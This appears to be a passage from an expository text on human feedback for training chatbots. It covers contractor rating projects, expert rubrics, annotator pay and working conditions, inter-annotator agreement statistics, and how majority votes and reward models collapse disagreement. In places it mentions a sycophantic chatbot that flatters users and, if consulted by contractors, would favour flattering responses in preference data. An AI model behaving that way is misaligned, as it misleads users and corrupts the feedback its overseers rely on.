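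The collection is less representative than one might expect from the number of volunteers. A few very active people wrote a large share of the messages. Most messages are in English or Spanish. Spanish is common because well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning publicised the project. The 270 people who answered a survey on the project's chat server were mostly men, though their education and knowledge of AI varied widely. Kilcher and colleagues suspected that some users entered text with automated tools, despite efforts to prevent copying.

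### Project Lily: rating real conversations

Cox (2026) reports in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media, that in September 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's contractors were reading real conversations between users and ChatGPT. For each task, a contractor read the user's prompt, summarised what the user seemed to want, and then rated and critiqued a set of responses from ChatGPT.

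The summary addresses a problem that OpenAI had already noted with InstructGPT. Contractors did not write the requests they judged, so they could misunderstand a request and reward the wrong answer. A written summary lets a reviewer see the misunderstanding, but it does not show what the user meant.

In Anthropic's early work, the crowdworker who asked for help also chose between the answers. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asks whether different people should do these two jobs to avoid sycophancy. A person who has just expressed an opinion may prefer the answer that agrees with it, while a stranger has less reason to.

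One of the Project Lily guides defines an excellent response as one that shows an understanding of the user's intent, gives accurate help, and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Other documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as if it were human. These aims can conflict, because a warm reply to someone in distress can easily include flattery or a claim to share the person's feelings. Each contractor has to decide how much warmth is appropriate.

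*I Work in Hollywood*, a first-person essay about similar work, shows how personal the material can be. The writer recalls grading replies to users who had asked whether their feelings were justified or whether they were lovable. Each reply got a grade from 1 to 5 and a written justification. Some replies told users that they definitely had autism or that a parent had bipolar disorder. The writer doubted that the users knew they had agreed to share such conversations.

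The dashboard for Project Lily leaves out usernames, but sometimes includes a summary of the user's earlier conversations and where the person may live. Some users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote. OpenAI told Cox that a model called Privacy Filter removes personal information before contractors see the conversations, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Under the guides, contractors must report any personal information they find. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

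### From rating answers to writing the criteria

Companies increasingly want annotators who can judge answers that most people cannot. According to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese version of a report by The Verge and New York Magazine, AI companies had begun to worry that ratings from general workers produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable for serious work. Programming was an exception because a computer can run the code and check the result. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so the companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write down what good work in their field requires.

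The report follows a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who took a job with Mercor, a company that sells training data. Several hundred people on her project invented questions users might ask. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer and then a detailed list of criteria, known as a rubric. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result.

A rubric breaks a professional's judgement into smaller questions. In this invented example, a tenant asks how to recover a deposit from a landlord who has ignored two emails.

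| Criterion | Points if met | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establishes which country's or state's law applies | 3 | Met | Not met |
| Suggests a written demand with a deadline | 3 | Met | Met |
| Mentions photographs or other evidence of the flat's condition | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Promises that the tenant will win | −4 | Not met | Met |
| **Total** | | **6** | **1** |

A general worker might well prefer response B, which is more reassuring and mentions the photographs. The rubric penalises the promise because a lawyer would know that nobody can make it. The rubric also lets someone without legal training, or another model, score new responses to the same question.

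Rubrics change who decides what "better" means. OpenAI wrote the standard for InstructGPT, and the contractors applied it to thousands of responses. With rubrics, specialists write part of the standard for each request. A response earns no points for anything they leave out, such as a time limit for going to court that the lawyer forgot to mention.

The same material can be used to test models as well as train them. Mercor's AI Productivity Index uses tasks and rubrics from experts to grade models on work in medicine, law, management consulting and investment banking, according to Fortune (2026).

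AI companies have shifted their hiring from generalist annotators toward specialists. Business Insider reported in late 2025 that xAI had cut more than 500 data labellers to concentrate on better-paid specialists, and that Scale AI had cut a team of generalists. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) describes companies recruiting bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors, in some cases for hundreds of dollars an hour. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) describes platforms offering specialists $100 an hour or more.

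Many of these workers need the money because work in their own professions is scarce. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time workers who annotate in their spare time, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Developers can therefore hire skilled people who might not have considered annotation a few years ago.

Some annotation work still goes to generalists. In *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*, the science journalist John Horgan (2026) reproduces a recruiting email that Mercor sent him in November 2026. It invited him to join a network of "generalist experts" who write prompts and reference answers and grade models' reasoning. Katya's second job at Mercor was also closer to the older kind of work. She judged whether a chatbot had followed instructions and used a suitable tone in conversations with real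 users, many of them apparently practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam.

Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $133 each. Mercor's chief executive said in September 2025 that its average pay was $95 an hour. If the rate is still similar, the average contractor works about an hour and a half a day. Many of the people who define good professional work for chatbots therefore probably do it part-time.

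### How a data contract runs

When a developer buys comparisons from a data company, the two first agree on instructions, often in a long document that covers priorities and unusual cases. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract, worth about $500,000, in which the data arrives in weekly batches over six weeks. The developer uses the early batches partly for calibration, checking the annotators' work, correcting misunderstandings and often discarding much of the data. By the fourth or fifth week, it hopes to see the data improve the model.

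The schedule leaves little room for delay because data companies assign their annotators weeks or months ahead, especially in high-demand areas such as mathematics and programming. The responses being compared should come from a recent version of the developer's own model. If the developer's training software is not ready, annotators may spend the last weeks comparing responses from a model the developer has little confidence in.

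Lambert thinks developers probably waste millions of dollars on data that never contributes to a finished model. Some data companies have delivered what they promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action. Developers are less rushed when they buy written answers.

### Pay, time limits and cancelled projects

Working conditions affect the data because annotators need time to judge carefully and have to understand what the developer wants. The clearest figures on data workers in the United States come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity. They surveyed 160 workers and interviewed 15.

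| Finding | Share or amount |
|---|---|
| Median pay | $15 an hour |
| Median paid time | 29 hours a week |
| Spend at least three hours a week waiting for tasks | 66% |
| Receive pay while no tasks are available | 30% |
| Regularly receive tasks for which they lack adequate training | 87% |

The survey is small, and its organisers campaign for better conditions, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry. The survey also covers more than chatbots. One interviewee rates the quality of Google's search results.

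The finding about time limits bears most directly on data quality. Many workers receive an estimated time for each task, and more than half of them said the estimate was often too short to do the task accurately. An annotator who has four minutes to compare two long answers can see which is better organised and sounds more confident, but may not have time to check whether either is true. The dataset doesn't distinguish hurried choices from careful ones, and the reward model is trained on both.

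AWU-CWA and TechEquity list unclear evaluation metrics among workers' complaints. Annotators who do not know how a company grades their work have a reason to guess what reviewers want and to avoid unusual judgements, even ones they believe are right. Their answers may then agree with each other without being more accurate.

Unpaid waiting lowers workers' effective hourly wage and encourages them to rush. A worker with 29 paid hours at $15 and eight unpaid hours of waiting earns less than $12 per hour at the computer. Conditions in poorer countries can be much worse. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) describes a Venezuelan in Colombia who works for five platforms and earns 5 to 25 cents per task, while Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI, offered experts $30 to $50 an hour. Scale AI replied that its hourly rates match or exceed the minimum wage in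 the countries where it operates.

Higher pay does not make the work secure. Katya's first project at Mercor stopped two days after she joined, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, and a training session began 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She accepted because she feared this work might disappear too, and she worked until she had to sleep.

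The same thing has happened on a larger scale. Musen, a project Mercor ran for Meta, had more than 5,000 workers at its peak, according to Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. Mercor ended the project without warning in November 2025, citing changes in its scope, although contractors had recently heard that it would last until the end of the year. Mercor offered workers a similar project at lower pay. The company called Business Insider's information inaccurate but did not say what was wrong.

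When a project closes, the developer loses annotators who have learned its instructions and corrected their early mistakes. If it later resumes the work with new people, it has to pay for calibration again. A developer can instead keep a small, stable team, but this gives a few people more influence over the model. OpenAI kept InstructGPT's team small so that its researchers could talk with people who did the work full-time. Of the 19 contractors who answered its survey, 17 agreed that the pay was fair and none disagreed.

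### Annotators who use AI

Some annotators use chatbots to do their work. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. One had used AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Another said companies fired people for using AI all the time.

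Internal rules forbid reviewers, who check other contractors' work, to use AI, including Grammarly and translation software. The rules also ban AI detectors such as GPTZero as unreliable. Reviewers look for repeated words, heavy use of dashes and suspiciously fast work, and must not tell contractors what made them suspicious. Mercor, which employed two of the people Cox interviewed, said its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. These checks presumably work best on careless users, since a contractor who asks a chatbot which response is better, waits a few minutes and clicks on its choice leaves no text for a reviewer to examine.

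Developers now deliberately train on a great deal of model-generated text, which is not bad training data in itself. When they do this, they can choose the model, write its instructions and test the results. When a contractor secretly uses a chatbot, the developer pays a person's wage for a judgement it could have generated for a fraction of the cost, and has no reason to treat that judgement differently from the rest of the data. The damage is greatest where people are supposed to correct the chatbot. If ChatGPT is too flattering and a contractor asks it to choose between two responses, it may choose the more flattering one, and the reward model will be trained on that choice as if it were a human preference.

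Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox about either choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst, but doubted that this made much difference when hundreds of others were rating too.

A calculation supports that doubt. Suppose 80% of honest annotators would prefer response A to response B. If 10% of all annotators choose at random, A's share falls to 77%. If that 10% instead always reverse their honest choice, it falls to 74%. The reward model would learn a smaller gap between the two responses but would still score A higher. Secret use of AI can do more harm, because contractors who consult the same chatbot tend to make the same mistakes, and collecting more comparisons from them does not cancel those mistakes out.

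## How often do annotators disagree, and why?

In published figures, two annotators comparing the same responses agree 63% to 77% of the time. Whether that is good depends on how often they would agree by chance. The reasons for disagreement also matter, because adding annotators can cancel out careless mistakes but cannot settle a difference in values.

### Raw agreement and agreement corrected for chance

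Raw agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It is misleadingly high when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose two annotators label replies "safe" or "unsafe" without reading them, and each picks "safe" at random 80% of the time. Both say "safe" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of replies and both say "unsafe" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they agree on 68%. If two annotators who do read the replies use the labels in the same proportions and agree on 76%, their agreement is only 8 percentage points higher than chance.

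Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the annotators achieved:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}=\frac{0.76-0.68}{1-0.68}=0.25$$

Here *P_o* is the observed agreement and *P_e* is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. If the labels were split evenly, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 76% observed agreement would give a kappa of 0.52. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, and it can handle more than two annotators and missing ratings.

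OpenAI and Anthropic reported raw agreement for their comparisons. The table adds rough values corrected for chance agreement, marked "about". They are calculated by ignoring ties and assuming that random choices would agree half the time. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a weighted kappa for two newer datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The weighting penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

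| Who is compared | What they judged | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meena's crowdworkers | Whether a reply is sensible | 76% | 0.42 (alpha) |
| Meena's crowdworkers | Whether a reply is specific | 66% | 0.30 (alpha) |
| OpenAI researchers, in earlier work on summarising | Which summary is better | About 73% | About 0.46 |
| InstructGPT's training contractors | Which response is better | 72.6% | About 0.45 |
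| InstructGPT's separate test group | Which response is better | 77.3% | About 0.55 |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers and its researchers, 2022 | Which response is better | About 63% | About 0.26 |
| MultiPref's annotators | Which response is better, and by how much | Not given | 0.27 (weighted kappa) |
| HelpSteer2's annotators | How helpful each response is, from 1 to 5 | Not given | 0.39 (weighted kappa) |

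The tasks differ in difficulty, so the rows are not a ranking. Anthropic's figure also measures agreement between two groups who may have had different ideas of a good answer, while the others measure agreement within one group. The InstructGPT rows suggest that OpenAI's screening test did little to increase agreement among the contractors themselves, since the group that had not taken it agreed more often.

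*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a convention that researchers should not draw conclusions from data with an alpha below 0.67. Every alpha in the table is far below that. But the convention comes from content analysis, where researchers base their conclusions directly on the labels. A reward model is trained on many thousands of comparisons, so random errors partly cancel out.

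An average agreement rate also doesn't show how disagreement is spread across pairs of responses. Two annotators would agree 73% of the time if annotators split 84 to 16 on every pair, so that each pair had a clear favourite. They would also agree 73% of the time if everyone chose the same response in 46% of pairs and chose at random in the rest, so that more than half the pairs had no favourite.

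Several ratings per pair are needed to tell these cases apart. MultiPref has four annotators for each of its 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of its 12,000. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators preferred opposite responses, with at least one preference more than slight, in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator judged one response significantly better while at least one other annotator judged the opposite response significantly better.

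The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the items with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues put them back. Agreement rates calculated without such items are a poor measure of how often annotators disagreed.

### DICES: more than a hundred opinions on each conversation

Each LaMDA reply had three safety raters, too few to reveal much about patterns of disagreement. For DICES, Aroyo and colleagues used the conversations in which people had tried to provoke LaMDA. They built one set of 990 conversations, each rated by 60 to 70 people from the United States and India, and another of 350, all rated by the same 123 people living in the United States.

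The raters answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, covering harm, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy breaches such as promoting a brand. A single "yes" made that person's rating unsafe. Raters took a median of two minutes per conversation, or almost 12 hours for the full set. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 people for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 produced 36,400 ratings, of which just over 60% were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. Two ratings drawn at random would match slightly less than half the time.

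A trust and safety expert at Google also labelled each of the 350 conversations, and a pool of five experts checked the labels. The crowd's majority label differed from the expert label on 34% of conversations. This included 30% that only the expert labelled unsafe and 4% that only the crowd's majority did.

The two groups probably drew the line between safe and unsafe in different places. The experts write the guidelines for raters and oversee safety evaluations, so they may have counted breaches of policy that an ordinary reader finds harmless. The majority rule also contributes, since a conversation that 45 of the 104 raters found unsafe can still count as safe. Carelessness is a poor explanation for such a lopsided result, because random slips should largely cancel out over 104 votes per conversation and should not lean so heavily towards "safe". The comparison does not show which group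 was right.

Differences between demographic groups are harder to interpret because they depend on how agreement is measured. Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did on a measure of reliability between raters. When agreement was measured by the share of a group that chose its most popular answer, white raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. One possible reason is that a group whose members nearly always say "safe" will have large majorities even if they don't agree on which conversations are the exceptions.

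These results measure agreement *within* groups, so they do not show that one group has stricter standards than another. The groups were also small, from 13 multiracial raters to 25 white raters. Some groups may have been more attentive than others. Based on the published counts before and after the quality check, it removed 14 of 61 men but only 5 of 62 women, and none of the 22 Latine raters. Higher agreement among Latine raters could therefore come partly from more careful work. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet separate sincere differences of belief from rater error, poor task design or low-quality items.

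### Does the same person give the same answer twice?

Two annotators can also disagree because neither has a settled opinion. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions they have never thought about, and may answer differently a few months later. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that much human feedback has the same weakness. They report that the median annotator in the PRISM dataset gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of similar prompt pairs.

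Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to describe their values and talk with 21 chatbots. Participants chose their own topics, but the researchers steered many of the conversations towards values and controversy. Up to four chatbots answered each opening prompt. Participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100 without showing them the number. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which then gave two answers per turn. The researchers gave no guidelines on what made an answer good because they wanted participants' own opinions.

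Participants' preferences differed even when the prompt was the same. For instance, religious and irreligious participants who asked whether God exists still differed in their preferences. In the American sample, no model was a participant's top choice more than 45% of the time when it appeared with other models.

Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to measure how similar prompts were in meaning, and counted two ratings by one person as conflicting if they were at least 15 points apart. They chose this threshold, about one standard deviation of the shifts in annotators' scores, to separate substantial changes from ordinary noise. Still, 15 points is a small move on a slider without numbers, and it may not change which of two answers a person prefers.

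The table that gives the 56.4% median also lists 683 pairs, of which 136 (19.9%) conflicted. The median seems to come from a larger collection in an appendix, where 54.9% of 43,933 pairs conflicted at the same similarity threshold.

Most of the 43,933 pairs of "similar prompts" were probably one prompt with several different answers. Kirk and colleagues count almost as many pairs in PRISM, 42,306, in which different models answered the same opening prompt. Participants were supposed to rate these answers differently. If one answer is excellent and another is evasive, scores of 90 and 40 are a sign of careful rating.

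Another result in the appendix supports this reading. The conflict rate stays between 54.0% and 55.0% however strict the similarity threshold is. If annotators were reacting to small changes in wording, the rate should fall as the prompts become more alike. The 56.4% figure does not show that the typical annotator is inconsistent.

The 136 conflicts in the smaller collection are better evidence, but many of these also involved different answers.

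| Condition | Conflicting pairs left |
|---|---|
| Same person, very similar prompts | 136 |
| Identical prompts | 135 |
| Identical responses too | 65 |
| Same model too | 44 |

The last 44 are real inconsistencies, and some are large. One person gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. But Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many identical pairs received consistent scores, so we can't calculate a rate to compare with the 56.4%.

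The repeats may not measure stability over time either, because they seem to have arisen mostly when one prompt received identical replies. This can easily happen when a model answers a greeting twice. A participant who sees the same greeting next to two sliders has little reason to set them carefully.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by cause, which they inferred from the content. They classed 25 as "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real preference, and 14 as preferences made up on the spot. They attributed four to confusion or inattention and one to a real but unsettled opinion. The non-attitudes included all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk, because the researchers could not imagine anyone having a stable preference about them. If they are right, most of the inconsistency does little harm, since it doesn't matter which of two identical greetings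 an annotator prefers.

A second dataset, PluriHarms, is a better test of the effect of wording. Its annotators scored the harm of prompts from 0 to 100, without answers whose differences could affect the scores. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, the two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

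Even here, it is debatable whether the paired prompts are "equivalent". In one pair, the first prompt is a question about how a security researcher would find an app's weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the second is a request for "detailed steps" that omits this condition. An annotator could reasonably find the second more harmful. The result shows that wording can matter a great deal, but three pairs are too few to establish how often it does.

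Ghafouri and colleagues also report that less consistent annotators gave lower harm scores, by 13 points on average. Here they measure inconsistency by how much a person's scores vary within a theme, such as self-harm, compared with random groups of that person's scores. Someone who gives 100 to every prompt about self-harm therefore counts as more consistent than someone who separates mild requests from serious ones. This way of measuring consistency may partly explain its link with higher harm scores.

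Annotators can be very consistent on other tasks. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) asked people to label how a facilitator should respond in online discussions, and deliberately repeated some items. Most participants were almost perfectly consistent, and several never changed their label on a repeated item. They were choosing from a few labels, one of which was much more common than the rest, so they were more likely to repeat an answer by chance than they would be on a 100-point slider.

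### When experts disagree on principle

Developers often hope that specialists will agree where crowdworkers do not. Jafari and colleagues tested this by having three certified psychiatrists rate 360 responses from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented mental health prompts. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going through the scales and discussing practice ratings. Each then separately scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it.

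The study's main measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of variation in the ratings that comes from differences between responses rather than from the raters or error. Values below 0.40 count as poor. The psychiatrists' ICCs ranged from 0.295 for active listening to 0.087 for boundaries, which covers how clearly a response states an AI system's limits. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20, meaning the psychiatrists agreed less than would be expected by chance.

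Random mistakes rarely produce a clearly negative alpha. It was negative here because one psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for boundaries, while Expert A mostly gave 3, 4 or 5. When A gave a 4, C gave a 2 in 96% of cases.

In interviews, C reported giving high marks only if a response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. C's reason was that a chatbot cannot know how isolated its users are or what help they can reach. A required only that the response suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Both had reasons for their standards and applied them consistently.

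The psychiatrists also had different overall priorities. Expert A asked first whether a response could hurt someone. Expert B worried about responses so cold that the person would close the chat and not try again. Expert C stressed that advice suited to one culture may be wrong for another. When Jafari and colleagues average the experts' scores, the result may not match any one expert's judgement.

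Low ICC values can make the disagreement seem larger than it was. If most responses are fairly good, their quality varies little, so even small disagreements lower the ICC sharply. Raters A and C gave identical scores in a third of their comparisons. Ratings typically differed from the average by about half a point on a five-point scale. Disagreement was greater for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts than for those that risked punishing behaviour linked to ADHD, but only by 0.14 of a point.

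Part of the study's case that C followed a coherent philosophy is also uncertain. Jafari and colleagues write that C, who gave the highest scores on the two harm scales, perceived the most potential harm. But elsewhere they describe 5 as the best score on every scale, which would mean C perceived the least. The evidence on boundaries does not have this problem, because the interviews explain the scores.

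Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would have helped, because it could have pushed the psychiatrists to conform and no test could show who was right. On boundaries, though, one extra line in the instructions would probably have produced near agreement: "Give a low score unless the response says that it comes from an AI." A could have followed that rule while still thinking it too strict, so the scores would have matched only because someone had decided the question in advance.

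The study included only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, so it cannot show how common such differences are. Each rated every response only once, so it also cannot measure how consistent each psychiatrist was. It does show that expertise alone doesn't guarantee agreement, which is unsurprising in psychiatry. In field trials of the profession's main diagnostic manual, clinicians' agreement on real patients ranged from a kappa of 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis.

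### Telling the causes apart

Researchers increasingly distinguish disagreement worth removing from disagreement worth keeping. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement noise when it comes from inattention, errors or unclear guidelines, and signal when it arises because people have to draw on their own beliefs. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the causes into those in the item, the task and the annotator, and notes that they interact. For example, annotators from different backgrounds may interpret an ambiguous sentence differently.

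Zhang and colleagues provide the most detailed count of the reasons annotators disagree when comparing chatbot responses. They read samples of the contested pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and noted what seemed to divide the annotators. A single disagreement could have several causes.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
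| A request with more than one sensible reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| How much expertise the response assumes | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In MultiPref, annotators also often disagreed about refusals, including which of two refusals was better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes.

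The researchers have good evidence about what the contested responses look like, but weaker evidence about why people chose as they did. Two responses nearly always differ in length, and reading them does not show whether length determined the choice. Three of the researchers independently classified the causes of disagreement in the same pairs and agreed only partly, with a kappa of just under 0.6. In PRISM, the models had been told to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, which removed the largest differences in length. People still disagreed for other reasons, and length, layout, refusals and similar features together explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

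A single label from each annotator is not enough to show why they disagree. If one person prefers response A and another prefers B, either may have been careless or misread the instructions, or the two may have understood the request differently or wanted different things from a chatbot. The right remedy depends on the cause, so developers need more evidence to choose one.

| Cause | Evidence that points to it | Remedy |
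|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Very fast answers, identical labels throughout, different answers to repeated items | More time, removing unreliable work, more votes |
| Unclear instructions | Annotators explain a criterion differently; agreement rises after a rewrite | Clearer rules, examples and practice with feedback |
| An ambiguous request | Annotators describe the user's aim differently | Asking the user, adding context or dropping the item |
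| Differing values | Each person is consistent and gives reasons, and the difference survives clear instructions | None that removes it; someone must decide how to use the different answers |

Repeating items is a cheap way to detect carelessness. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating about 5% of items, with at least 20 others in between so that annotators don't remember their first answer. In their example, a batch of 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each would need 500 repeats, adding $250 to a cost of $5,000. Each annotator needs 15 to 20 repeats for a reliable estimate.

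Having annotators label the same item again cannot show whether they disagree because their values differ or because of a consistent misunderstanding. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will look consistent. The developer has to ask them what they meant, as Jafari and colleagues did in their interviews. Comparing the summaries that two contractors write for the same request in Project Lily could also expose an ambiguous request.

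Collecting more votes per label works well when annotators make mistakes independently. If each annotator is right 75% of the time, the majority of three is right 84% of the time and the majority of five 90%. But if unclear instructions mislead most annotators, extra votes make the wrong label more likely. If each annotator is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three is right 35% of the time and the majority of five 32%.

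When people want different things, extra votes also help show how many people hold each preference. Suppose 60% of users prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones. Five annotators might split three to two or agree completely, depending on who is working that day. A hundred annotators will come close to the true split, so a developer can see that about 40% of users would be less happy with short answers.

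## What happens to disagreement when ratings become one training signal?

If 60% of users prefer one response and 40% prefer another, a reward model still has to give each response a single score. Disagreement can disappear when developers combine several annotators' votes into one label, and again when they train the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses.

### What a majority vote discards

Developers who collect several votes on a pair of responses often keep only the majority's choice. A 5–0 vote and a 3–2 vote then produce the same training example.

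Majority voting also exaggerates the lead of the more popular response, and larger panels exaggerate it more. Suppose a developer draws annotators at random from a population that prefers response A to response B by 60% to 40%. If the dataset records every vote separately, A wins about 60% of the examples. If panels of five vote and the dataset records only each panel's majority choice, A wins 68%. With panels of 101, A wins about 98%. A larger panel's vote counts measure the split more accurately, but the dataset loses that information when it keeps only the majority choice.

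### One reward model for a divided population

Now suppose the developer keeps every vote. Let *d* be the reward model's score for A minus its score for B. The average loss on this pair is

$$L(d)=-0.6\log\sigma(d)-0.4\log\sigma(-d)$$

The derivative of the loss is σ(*d*) − 0.6, so the loss is lowest when σ(*d*) = 0.6. This gives *d* = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With that gap, the reward model predicts that 60% of people will choose A, which matches the split in the ratings.

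The split between raters can disappear when the developer optimises the chatbot. At the optimum of RLHF, each response's probability is proportional to its starting probability times *e*^(*r*/β), where *r* is the response's reward and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If A and B start out equally likely and A's reward is 0.41 higher, the odds of A over B become *e*^(0.41/β), or about 1.5^(1/β).

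| KL coefficient β | Odds of A over B | How often the chatbot gives A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |

With Anthropic's early coefficient of 0.001, the optimum would be to give A practically every time.

The calculation assumes that only two responses are possible, that the votes come from a large and representative sample, that the reward model fits them exactly, that the training objective has no pretraining term, and that training reaches the optimum. In practice, training stops earlier. The result also depends on the starting probabilities. If the old model gave B 90% of the time, the new one would give A only 14% of the time with β = 1, and 87% with β = 0.1. The direction of the effect seems to hold in real models. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) cites evidence that optimising against a single reward model makes a chatbot's outputs more uniform.

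Matching the population's split would not necessarily please more people than always giving the majority's answer. Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, and a chatbot gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, regardless of who is asking. Users then get the answer they prefer in 52% of cases (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Always giving A raises this to 60%, but the 40% who prefer B never get their preferred answer.

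### Why the ranking follows the Borda count

With three or more responses, a reward model may not even rank the majority's first choice highest. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what they call hidden context, meaning anything that influences annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. The annotator's identity is one example. They prove that a reward model trained on such data ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. For *n* responses, it can be written as

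$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b)$$

where *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of people who prefer *a* to *b*. The Borda count is therefore a response's average share of the vote against each of the others.

The reason is visible in the loss. Setting its derivative with respect to the score of *a* to zero gives

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)=\sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b)$$

Training adjusts the score of response *a* until its total predicted wins equal its actual wins. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the scores and the Borda counts rank the responses in the same order. The proof assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing any two responses, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

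Suppose a chatbot can give a short, medium or long answer to a question about removing a stain. Sixty percent of its users like the short answer best, then medium, then long. The other 40% like medium best, then long, then short.

| Answer | Against short | Against medium | Against long | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
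| Long | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

The short answer is the first choice of 60% of users, so a majority prefers it to each of the other two. But the reward model ranks the medium answer first and predicts that 58% of users prefer it to the short one, when 60% prefer the short one. If all three answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the optimised chatbot gives the medium answer about 95% of the time.

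This may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks the medium answer last. However, the result depends on which answers the developer includes. Without the long answer, the short one beats the medium one by 60% to 40%, so the medium one wins only when the developer adds an answer that everyone likes less than it. Taking a majority vote on each pair would put the short answer first even with the long one included, so majority voting sometimes protects the most popular choice better than keeping every vote.

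Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who like short answers chose long over medium, the medium answer's Borda count would fall to 40% and the short answer would win. But those annotators would need to know what others prefer and act together, which is difficult for contractors who see one pair at a time.

Real training only approximates an election. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports the objection that elections have a fixed list of candidates, but a chatbot can generate a vast range of responses and changes while developers collect votes.

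Comparisons also don't record how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. Suppose mentioning them harms the 80% of users who are well off by 1 point each and benefits the rest by 20 points each. Users gain 3.2 points on average, but 80% of them would still prefer an answer that leaves the grants out.

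Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no training method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone. But the two rankings agree if the hidden differences behave like random noise that affects every response in the same way. They also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could favour people with extreme views.

### Three experiments on combining votes

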